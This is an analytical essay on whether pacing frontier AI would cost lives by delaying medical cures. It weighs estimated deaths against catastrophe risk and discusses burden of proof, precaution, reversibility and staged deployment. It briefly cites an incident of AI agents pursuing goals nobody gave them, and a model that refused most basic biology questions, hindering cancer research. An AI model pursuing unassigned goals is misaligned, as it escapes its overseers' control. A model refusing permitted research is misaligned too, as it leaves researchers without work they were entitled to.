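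Shimabukuro also describes the first human trial of an AI-designed vaccine against a family of coronaviruses, run by the University of Cambridge and the company DIOSynVax. The 39 healthy volunteers developed immune responses to the viruses that cause COVID-19 and SARS, and to related bat viruses that have not yet infected people. Such a vaccine could matter a great deal in a future pandemic, but a trial that small can't show whether it prevents disease.

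Other drugs have got further in testing. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that researchers found with the help of physics simulations and machine learning, succeeded in large final-stage trials in 2025. It may improve many people's lives, but psoriasis seldom kills.

An earlier count suggests that AI had done more to make drugs safe than to make them effective. Jayatunga and colleagues reported in 2024 that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had passed phase I trials, which mainly test safety. That is well above the industry's usual rate. Only 4 of 10 had passed phase II, which first tests whether a drug works, and that is about normal. The phase II figure is very uncertain because it covers so few drugs, but it fits Pierson's point that designing a molecule that behaves well in the body is easier than knowing which molecule will stop a disease.

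Opinions differ on how quickly this will change. According to Pierson, Amodei predicted in 2024 that superhuman AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade and reduce cancer deaths by 95%. Most of the AI experts in a survey she advised expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. In March 2026 Fortune reported that the chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly found AI "not particularly good" at problems in biology and chemistry. Models have improved a lot since then, so his remark is poor evidence of what they can do now.

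The length of trials makes the five-to-ten-year forecast harder to meet. A drug that needs seven or eight years of trials and review has to start them by about 2028 to reach patients by 2036. AI would therefore have to find cures for most major diseases within about two years, or trials would have to become much quicker. Faster trials are sometimes possible. The first COVID-19 vaccines went from design to emergency authorisation in less than a year, because governments paid for several steps at once and infections were so common that the trials produced results quickly, but few diseases meet those conditions.

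### Whether slower models would delay cures

If laboratories discover a drug a year later, it reaches patients a year later, however long its trials take. The length of trials is therefore no reason to conclude that slowing AI would hardly matter to patients.

But such a delay may not reduce the number of drugs tested when drugs are already waiting for trials. Suppose hospitals can test 100 new drugs a year, 200 are waiting, and laboratories find another 150 each year. If slower AI cut discoveries to 110 a year, hospitals would still test 100. In this case, faster AI would mainly lengthen the queue, and funding more trials would help patients more.

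Amodei expects a queue like this. He warned in June that without reform, AI would "jam or overload" the system that regulators use to assess drugs. If he is right, patients may gain more from the reforms he wants than from faster models.

Even when drug candidates are already waiting for trials, a better model could help by improving the choice of which ones to test. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials gets approved. If better selection raised that to two in ten, the 100 drugs that hospitals test each year would lead to 20 approvals instead of 10. Delaying the model by a year would then mean ten fewer new drugs from that year's trials.

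Better drugs would also need smaller trials, as Amodei points out. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. If AI led to drugs with much larger effects, the same hospitals could test far more of them. The queue for trials is a good reason to doubt that every month of slower AI would delay cures by a full month, but it doesn't show that there would be no delay.

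### Specialised tools and general models

Pacing would affect some kinds of medical AI more than others. The July statement is about automated AI development, and Amodei's proposed limits apply to frontier models. AlphaFold and programs that read scans do one kind of job and don't improve themselves, and the software behind rentosertib was built for drug discovery. People could keep improving these tools during a slowdown. If medicine needed only these tools, pacing would do patients almost no harm.

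The Argument, an online magazine, asks how powerful AI has to be before it starts helping science. If existing general models are already useful, scientists would keep them under pacing and lose only the difference between the models they have and the better ones they would otherwise have had. That difference would grow slowly at first. If models improved at half the normal speed for two years, they would end up one year behind, with an average lag of about six months over that period.

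However, the difference may be large, because general models now do much scientific work. Pierson's doctoral students used to write their own code to analyse medical data. Now they describe what they want in plain English and AI does the rest, so they work almost like professors. One recently came to her excited about a medical discovery made with AI's help. *Eye on AI*, an article for the American Association for Cancer Research, reports that several groups are testing AI agents as "co-scientists", which may shorten the path from ideas to treatments. Shantanu Jain, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, describes today's AI as "accelerating scientific research", but he still wanted the option to slow AI down.

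General models can also connect information that separate programs can't. Cancer research produces more genetic, clinical and imaging data than any team can combine, as Faster, Please! notes, and a single model that could combine all of it might suggest treatments that no specialised tool would find. In a debate hosted by The Argument, one side answered that language models do well on tasks where they can check the answer, but that curing cancer involves many tasks where they can't. That is a limit today, but a good experiment is one way to check an answer, and a more capable model might plan better experiments.

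The case that delay matters is stronger in 2026 than it was against the 2023 pause letter. It would be stronger still if its supporters could name a treatment that current models have failed to find and the next generation would probably find. Without such an example, estimates of the loss from delay depend mostly on how one expects the technology to develop.

Some safety measures hinder medical research more directly than pacing does. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June, it feared that people might use it to develop biological weapons, so the model initially refused to answer most basic questions about biology. Anthropic described this restriction as temporary, but Pierson points out that it made the model far less useful for cancer research than weaker, older models. A few days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by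 shutting it down entirely. Scientists lost a tool that already existed, which is a much clearer loss than a delay to a future model. With more time before release, a developer could perhaps have built a safeguard that blocked dangerous requests without hindering cancer researchers, so pacing might even have helped medicine in this case.

### How much safety would justify the delay

The table assumes a world population of 8.3 billion and that AI would eventually prevent 30 million deaths a year. That is about half of all deaths worldwide, and roughly what "most major diseases" would mean. The table shows how many deaths would result from delays of different lengths, and how much each delay would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe for the lives saved to equal the lives lost.

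| Delay to frontier models | Resulting delay to cures | Deaths from the delay | Reduction needed if the catastrophe kills everyone | Reduction needed if it kills one person in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 15 million | 0.2 percentage points | 1.8 percentage points |
| 1 year | 1 year | 30 million | 0.4 percentage points | 3.6 percentage points |
| 10 years | 5 years | 150 million | 1.8 percentage points | 18 percentage points |
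| 10 years | 10 years | 300 million | 3.6 percentage points | 36 percentage points |

On these numbers, someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone should accept a one-year delay if it removes about a tenth of that risk. Amodei expects an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly, so his position is consistent even given his optimism about the cures. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% should reject the delay, because it would lead to more deaths than it could prevent.

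Amodei thinks the botnet he describes could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but that would not be enough to justify pacing. American regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million, so $300 billion of damage is equivalent to about 23,000 deaths, far fewer than a year without the cures would cause. Pacing has to be justified by the much worse disasters that he thinks could follow as AI becomes more powerful, and the evidence for those is less direct. The Hugging Face incident is evidence that AI agents can pursue goals nobody gave them, but it doesn't establish how likely they are to kill millions of people.

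The 2040 proposal is harder to defend on these terms, though not impossible. Over ten years, other medical research could find some of the cures, which would reduce the loss of life from delay. But safety research could also run out of easy progress, and the later years of delay would then lead to as many deaths as the early ones while providing less protection. Supporters need to believe both that the risk is at least several percentage points and that reducing it would take many years. Many do, and so they expect the delay to prevent more than the 300 million deaths it would cause.

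## How the cases compare, and what evidence each side should bring

| Case | Is the benefit measured or forecast? | How long does the safety measure delay it? | Who gains from speed, and who bears the risk? | Is a mistake reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | Measured in trials, though often by a surrogate | Reviews averaged 30 months in 1967, after years of trials | Patients, on both counts | Mostly, by withdrawing the drug |
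| Driverless cars | Injuries measured for Waymo, deaths forecast | Indefinitely where a state bans them, otherwise unclear | Passengers and other road users, on both counts | Mostly, by taking the cars off the road |
| Medical AI | Deaths measured for a few products | Seldom estimated; a trial like CONCERN takes about a year | Patients, on both counts | Mostly, if someone monitors the results |
| General AI laws | Forecast | Probably very little for disclosure rules, months if a model fails its tests | Future patients gain, and anyone could be caught in a disaster | Not if the disaster happens |
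| Military AI | Asserted, without public figures | No delay shown | One side's soldiers gain, and mostly the other side's civilians bear the risk | The policy is, but a strike is not |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | Forecast | 9.4 years in the main example | People alive now gain, and everyone bears the risk, including future generations | No |
| Pacing frontier models | Forecast | A year or two for Amodei, about ten years for the 2040 plan | Future patients gain, and everyone bears the risk | A slowdown probably is, but a catastrophe is not |

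The largest claims have the weakest evidence. The estimate that driverless cars could save 28,000 Americans a year starts from the measured injury rate of existing software, while the estimate that 27 million deaths might follow from a six-month delay to very powerful AI depends on medicine that nobody has invented. People who make the larger claim aren't necessarily careless, since a technology can't have a safety record before it exists, but Waymo's success is no reason to be more confident about cures for ageing.

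Mistakes are also harder to reverse further down the table, and the people who gain are less often the ones who chose the risk. Military AI is an exception to the pattern in the evidence. Its uses are specific and its error rate can be measured, so evidence is lacking mostly because of secrecy.

The length of the delay is often the least certain part of the comparison. Supporters of speed have usually estimated how many lives a technology would save, but not how long a particular rule would delay it. Drug approval is the only field where researchers have studied that question for decades, and one of the most useful reforms there was hiring more reviewers.

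### Two complaints about the burden of proof

People who want stricter rules complain that they have to prove harm, while governments accept benefits based on forecasts. The fight over SB 1047 supports their complaint. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Governor Newsom's demand for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", and a letter from members of Congress who found little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. Nobody held the bill's opponents to the same standard when one of them predicted that it would threaten advances against Alzheimer's disease.

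Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm, wanted no new rules until people understood AI's "marginal risks", meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. By the same standard, Andreessen should estimate AI's marginal benefit, the number of lives it would save beyond those that medicine would save without it.

*Regulating AI* (2026) found a similar imbalance in policy reports from American states. The reports often presented AI as unavoidable and revolutionary, and barely discussed slowing or refusing it. The paper describes an alternative in which a technology's promoters must show evidence of benefits that would justify its spread.

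Opponents of regulation make the opposite complaint, that governments weigh a speculative catastrophe against deaths that are certain to happen. The think tank ITIF (2019) was already objecting to policies "too focused on preventing hypothetical worst-case scenarios". The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence aren't meaningful, because there are no past data to check them against.

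The range of expert opinion lends this complaint some support. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) says there is no realistic path to that outcome for at least three years. The two views are compatible if the danger comes later, but neither is based on counting past cases.

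Both complaints are partly right. People will certainly die of cancer next year, but the number faster AI would save is a forecast, just like the number a catastrophe would kill. Someone who opposes Waymo because of an imagined danger is setting speculation against evidence. But opposing pacing because of cures that might arrive in 2035 sets one forecast against another, so that argument is no more factual than the other side's.

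### When missing evidence is a reason to regulate

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, for example by banning a release. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to assess risks or report incidents. A government that lacks information may have good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it also has a reason to adopt process rules, because they provide that information.

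They list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, monitoring after release and whistleblower protection. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15, and the United States had fully adopted one, a national AI institute. California's SB 53 has since added safety frameworks and incident reports.

They also give reasons to expect the existing evidence to understate the risks. Companies choose what to publish. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also hard to measure, and others have never happened before. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew. Nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, by the arithmetic that Kalra and Paddock applied to cars.

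Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence to the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which funded doubt to delay regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, because Frances Kelsey's demand for proof kept thalidomide off the American market. Demanding proof delays whichever side has to provide it. Tobacco's critics had to prove harm, whereas the maker of thalidomide had to prove safety.

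One article that Casper and colleagues criticized was *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in 2024 by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers. It argued that evidence of a risk should meet a high standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues thought its proposed milestones were too vague for anyone to tell when they had been met.

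The two groups agree on more than this suggests. By 2025 Bommasani and many of the same researchers were urging governments to encourage tests before release, require companies to disclose safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers. Most of these measures resemble items on Casper and colleagues' list. One of the seventeen, Emma Pierson, hopes for slower AI despite having a high risk of cancer, so someone can ask for evidence without wanting faster AI. The two groups still disagree mainly about rules that commit a government to a lot, such as a long pause.

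Casper and colleagues are too quick to assume that process rules impose little burden. In Frazier's story, a bias audit, which is a process rule, ruins a start-up because there aren't enough auditors. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) applies the EU's legal test for such burdens to evaluations of AI models. Under that test, a measure must be suitable and necessary, and its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. Deaths from delay should count as part of that burden if someone can show that the measure causes a delay.

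### Who supplies the evidence

Some on the safety side worry that companies will overwhelm regulators with technical material that only they can produce. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this on 2,664 public comments about 40 proposed American rules and requests for information on AI. They used a language model to extract the citations, then compared commenters, controlling for comment length. Businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

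So businesses do not appear to be overwhelming American regulators with citations. The study counts sources, though, and doesn't show how good they are or whether anyone read them. A company could also influence a rule with one unpublished table of crash data and no citations. All types of commenter cited their own work, and a few organisations accounted for more than half of these self-citations. Tran and colleagues also describe earlier research, which found that congressional committees and think tanks on opposite political sides rarely cite the same science. Only 5% of the papers they cited were cited by both sides.

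If each side brings its own literature, a government needs a way to find out what experts agree on. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that the AI field has many ways to produce evidence and a few ways to summarise it, but no established way to form a consensus. He wants NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, to learn from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors express uncertainty in standard terms tied to probabilities and can record their dissent.

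A panel like this could estimate the benefits of AI as well as the risks. It might ask how many years sooner a given cancer treatment would arrive if models improved at full speed. Bommasani acknowledges that industry's large role in NeurIPS could compromise the process, but thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage this. A harder problem is that agreement among experts cannot replace missing data. If fifty experts guess at the chance of extinction, recording the spread of their answers is more honest than averaging them.

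### The precautionary principle

Many people would resolve the doubt by leaning towards caution. The best-known form of this idea is the precautionary principle, which began in environmental law. Its weak version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strong version, in a 1998 statement by a group of environmentalists, scientists and officials called the Wingspread Declaration, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

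In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) accepts the weak version but argues that the strong one "leads in no direction at all". The strong version forbids nuclear power because it might cause an accident, but it also forbids giving up nuclear power, because the country may then burn more coal, which also endangers health. Drug approval has the same structure because it also has two possible errors.

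Sunstein thinks the strong version seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. People dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and they count a benefit that never arrives as a missed gain rather than a loss. This helps explain why the victims of wrongful delay get so little attention. People also judge a danger by how easily they can think of an example, which can favour either side. Cancer comes to mind more easily than an AI catastrophe, because most people know someone who has had cancer and there is no AI catastrophe to remember.

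Opponents of the precautionary principle sometimes propose an "innovation principle", which presumes that a new technology should go ahead. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, notes that each principle has its own interest groups and asks whether the two are incompatible as guides for governing AI. In its strong form, each principle gives a definite answer only by ignoring either the deaths a new technology could prevent or the deaths it could cause.

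Defenders of precaution reply that risks on both sides aren't necessarily equal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* points out that a country can avoid some offshore drilling by saving energy, which carries no appreciable risk. The equivalent in AI is a measure that causes almost no delay, such as publishing test results. The reply works for measures like that, but not for a ten-year delay, during which many people could die.

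Sunstein later defended two narrower principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006): regulators who know little about an irreversible harm should pay to keep the option of preventing it later, and they should take special precautions against the worst outcomes when those would be catastrophic. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he describes the payment as a premium for staying flexible while new information comes in.

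Irreversibility alone cannot settle the matter, because a patient who dies during a delay has also suffered an irreversible harm. But if a delay turns out to be a mistake, the survivors can end it, whereas extinction would leave nobody to correct anything.

A government that accepts the precautionary principle may not have to act on it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines whether the principle in international law requires states to regulate AI or only justifies it, and what part weighing costs and benefits should play. If the principle only justifies regulation, a state could accept it and still reject a pause because it judged that too many people would die waiting.

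### Why waiting is worth more when a mistake is permanent

Reversibility can greatly change how many people a harmful product kills. Suppose a new product has an 80% chance of saving 1,000 lives a year for ten years, and a 20% chance of killing 3,000 people a year instead. A one-year study would show which it does. If a company releases the product without the study and it turns out to be harmful, it kills 3,000 people if the company notices the harm after a year and can withdraw it, but 30,000 over ten years if the company can't.

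Launching now saves an expected 0.8 × 10,000 = 8,000 lives. We then subtract 0.2 × 3,000 = 600 expected deaths if the mistake is reversible, or 0.2 × 30,000 = 6,000 if it isn't. Waiting for the study gives up the first year's benefit but avoids all the harm, so it saves 0.8 × 9,000 = 7,200.

| | Launch now | Study for a year, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake is reversible | 7,400 lives saved | 7,200 lives saved |
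| Mistake is permanent | 2,000 lives saved | 7,200 lives saved |

A separate study isn't worth the wait if people can withdraw the product, because they can study it after launch. If they can't withdraw it, waiting for the study saves 5,200 more lives, even though the product is no more likely to be harmful.

The gain from waiting comes entirely from what people learn. Launching after a year in which they learned nothing would save 800 fewer lives than launching at once if the mistake is reversible, and 200 fewer if it is permanent. But when the mistake is permanent, the study is worth the delay as long as it catches more than about 4% of harmful products.

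This is why Irving's title, if true, is a problem for both sides. If nobody can learn the most important facts about AI until it is too late, a short pause to gather those facts is pointless, and so is demanding proof of danger before regulating. The decision then depends on the odds alone. In this example, launching is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 25%, and otherwise the product should never be launched. The real situation is probably less extreme, because we can learn something about future models by testing today's.

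### Whether a pause can be undone

The calculation assumes that a government which waits can go ahead later. In a November post, *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that this assumption is safe. She thinks stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding stopping too much, and that badly designed rules will mostly slow AI down, which she also considers a minor error. She compares people who fear that AI would never restart to someone on fire who doesn't want the fire put out, in case they can never get warm again.

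She calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" by comparison, which is true only if the risk of extinction is large. On the figures used for pacing, a ten-year delay to cures could mean 300 million deaths. That is less than 4% of the world's population, so she is right that extinction would be far worse. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% would be right to worry more about the delay.

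The opposite view appeared on the same website that month. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on a huge flow of investment, which a pause would probably end and which would be difficult to restart. Progress would then depend only on gradual improvements in computer chips. In wolajacy's view, never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

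The argument about investment is better evidence for a long delay than for a permanent one. If chips keep improving, the cost of training a given model keeps falling, so restarting would cost less every year. History has examples of both outcomes. Biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and resumed them under safety rules within about two years. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the ban was still in place half a century later.

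How much the danger of a permanent ban matters depends on what people value. Bostrom's figures are 1,400 years of life with superintelligence and 40 without. With those figures, and a pause that would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 15%, someone who cares only about how long people alive today will live should accept the pause if it has less than about a 6% chance of becoming permanent (ignoring deaths during the pause). Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive could accept a much higher chance, since people would go on living under a permanent ban. Grace and her opponent may therefore disagree about how bad a ban would be as well as how likely it is.

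Another objection is that enforcing a ban would require too much surveillance. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that when the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause, the brain-implant entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". For now, a government could watch a fairly small number of large data centres. As chips improved, developers could train a dangerous model at smaller sites, and the surveillance would have to spread. This is a serious objection to a very long ban. But it also makes a ban less likely to become permanent through neglect, because governments would have to keep working to maintain it.

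### What the public has been asked

Most Americans say they would accept slower AI in return for more safety. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked 3,128 adults to choose between two policies. The first was to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and the second was to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. 80% chose the first, 9% chose the second, and the rest were unsure. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to take their time and get AI right, even if that delayed breakthroughs.

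Neither question mentioned cures. The closest word was "breakthroughs", which someone answering might take to mean a better phone. The questions also didn't specify the length of the delay or the size of the risk, so the answers show a general preference for caution but not how many years people would wait for a cancer drug. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for slower AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and found that 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built.

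A better survey would split its sample at random. Half the respondents would get the usual question, and the other half would also read that the delay might postpone treatments for cancer and Alzheimer's disease by a year. With a further split, some respondents could also read a stated chance of catastrophe. If support for caution stayed strong among people who had read both, that would be good evidence against the claim that the public wants cures as fast as possible. If support fell sharply, supporters of pacing could no longer cite the existing polls with much confidence.

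### What each side should have to show

Each side should first state what it is comparing its proposal with. Someone who warns of deaths from delay should say how many people the product would save, how long the rule would delay it, and what would save those people without the product. Someone who proposes a rule should say how much harm it would prevent that existing law does not.

Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, thinks existing law, with some changes, is enough. He argues that there is no "one" AI to regulate, only tools with different uses in medicine, commerce and defence. His argument is persuasive for a faulty diagnostic program, whose maker patients can sue, but much less so for an irreversible disaster, since courts usually act after the harm.

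Numerical estimates are useful even when they are very uncertain. Sunstein describes a plan to tighten the American limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives a year or more than a hundred. The regulator then valued a life at roughly $6 million, so the rule had to save about 33 people a year to be worthwhile. The range doesn't settle the question, but researchers know they need to find out whether the rule would save more people than that. They can't check a claim that a law "will cost lives" in the same way, because it includes no estimate to test.

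The evidence required should also depend on what could go wrong. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes setting the standard before testing where possible, and justifying it by how severe an error would be, who would suffer from it, whether it could be reversed and what the alternatives are. The paper also warns against averaging everything into a single risk score, because good results in one area can hide a serious weakness in another. Sunstein similarly suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only research, stronger evidence public disclosure, and still stronger evidence controls.

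Staged deployment applies this to a single product and suits most of the reversible cases in the table. Its main weakness is that developers may expand too quickly between stages. If a system has served *n* people without serious harm, the rate of harm could still be about 3/*n*. Expanding to ten times as many people could then harm about 30 of them during the next stage, however large *n* is. Doubling the number of people at each stage limits this to about six. Slower expansion delays the benefit, so the right pace depends on how many people the system is likely to save.

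Limiting the number of users gives much less protection against a disaster that one user could cause, or that could happen before release. Developers of frontier models need to expand what the system can do in stages, as well as who can use it. For example, they could first test it without internet access, and give it more tools and freedom only as it passes further tests. If training itself is the source of danger, the stages have to start during training.

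This evidence is useful only if companies publish it. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, because a document about a known fault can lose them a lawsuit. Mandatory disclosure reduces that incentive to stay silent. The most useful data include both harm and use, like Waymo's crashes and miles, because a list of accidents alone can't show whether a system is safer than the alternative. People who warn of catastrophe should also publish their reasoning, including which test results would make them less worried.

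Expiry dates would help with measures that outlive their purpose. The law under which drug companies pay for faster reviews lapses every five years unless Congress renews it, which gives legislators a regular chance to review its results. A pause could have a similar deadline, which would partly address the fear that it might become permanent. But if the danger is irreversible, it would be reckless to let the pause lapse just because legislators failed to agree. A pause could instead end when developers pass specified tests, with a fixed date for reviewing whether the tests still make sense. People who disagree about how soon AI will be dangerous can still agree in advance how to respond to a particular test result.

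A speaker's financial interest is a reason to check a claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen researchers behind the 2024 article had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. They were right to object, and several of the researchers have since listed such ties, but the ties don't make the argument for evidence any better or worse. Decker's post against a unilateral halt opens by naming its sponsor, the AI company Mechanize, so readers know to look closely at his forecast. When a claim rests on data, the best check is for other people to repeat the analysis, as Waymo's published crash data allow. Safety organisations also have donors and reputations to protect, so their estimates need the same scrutiny.
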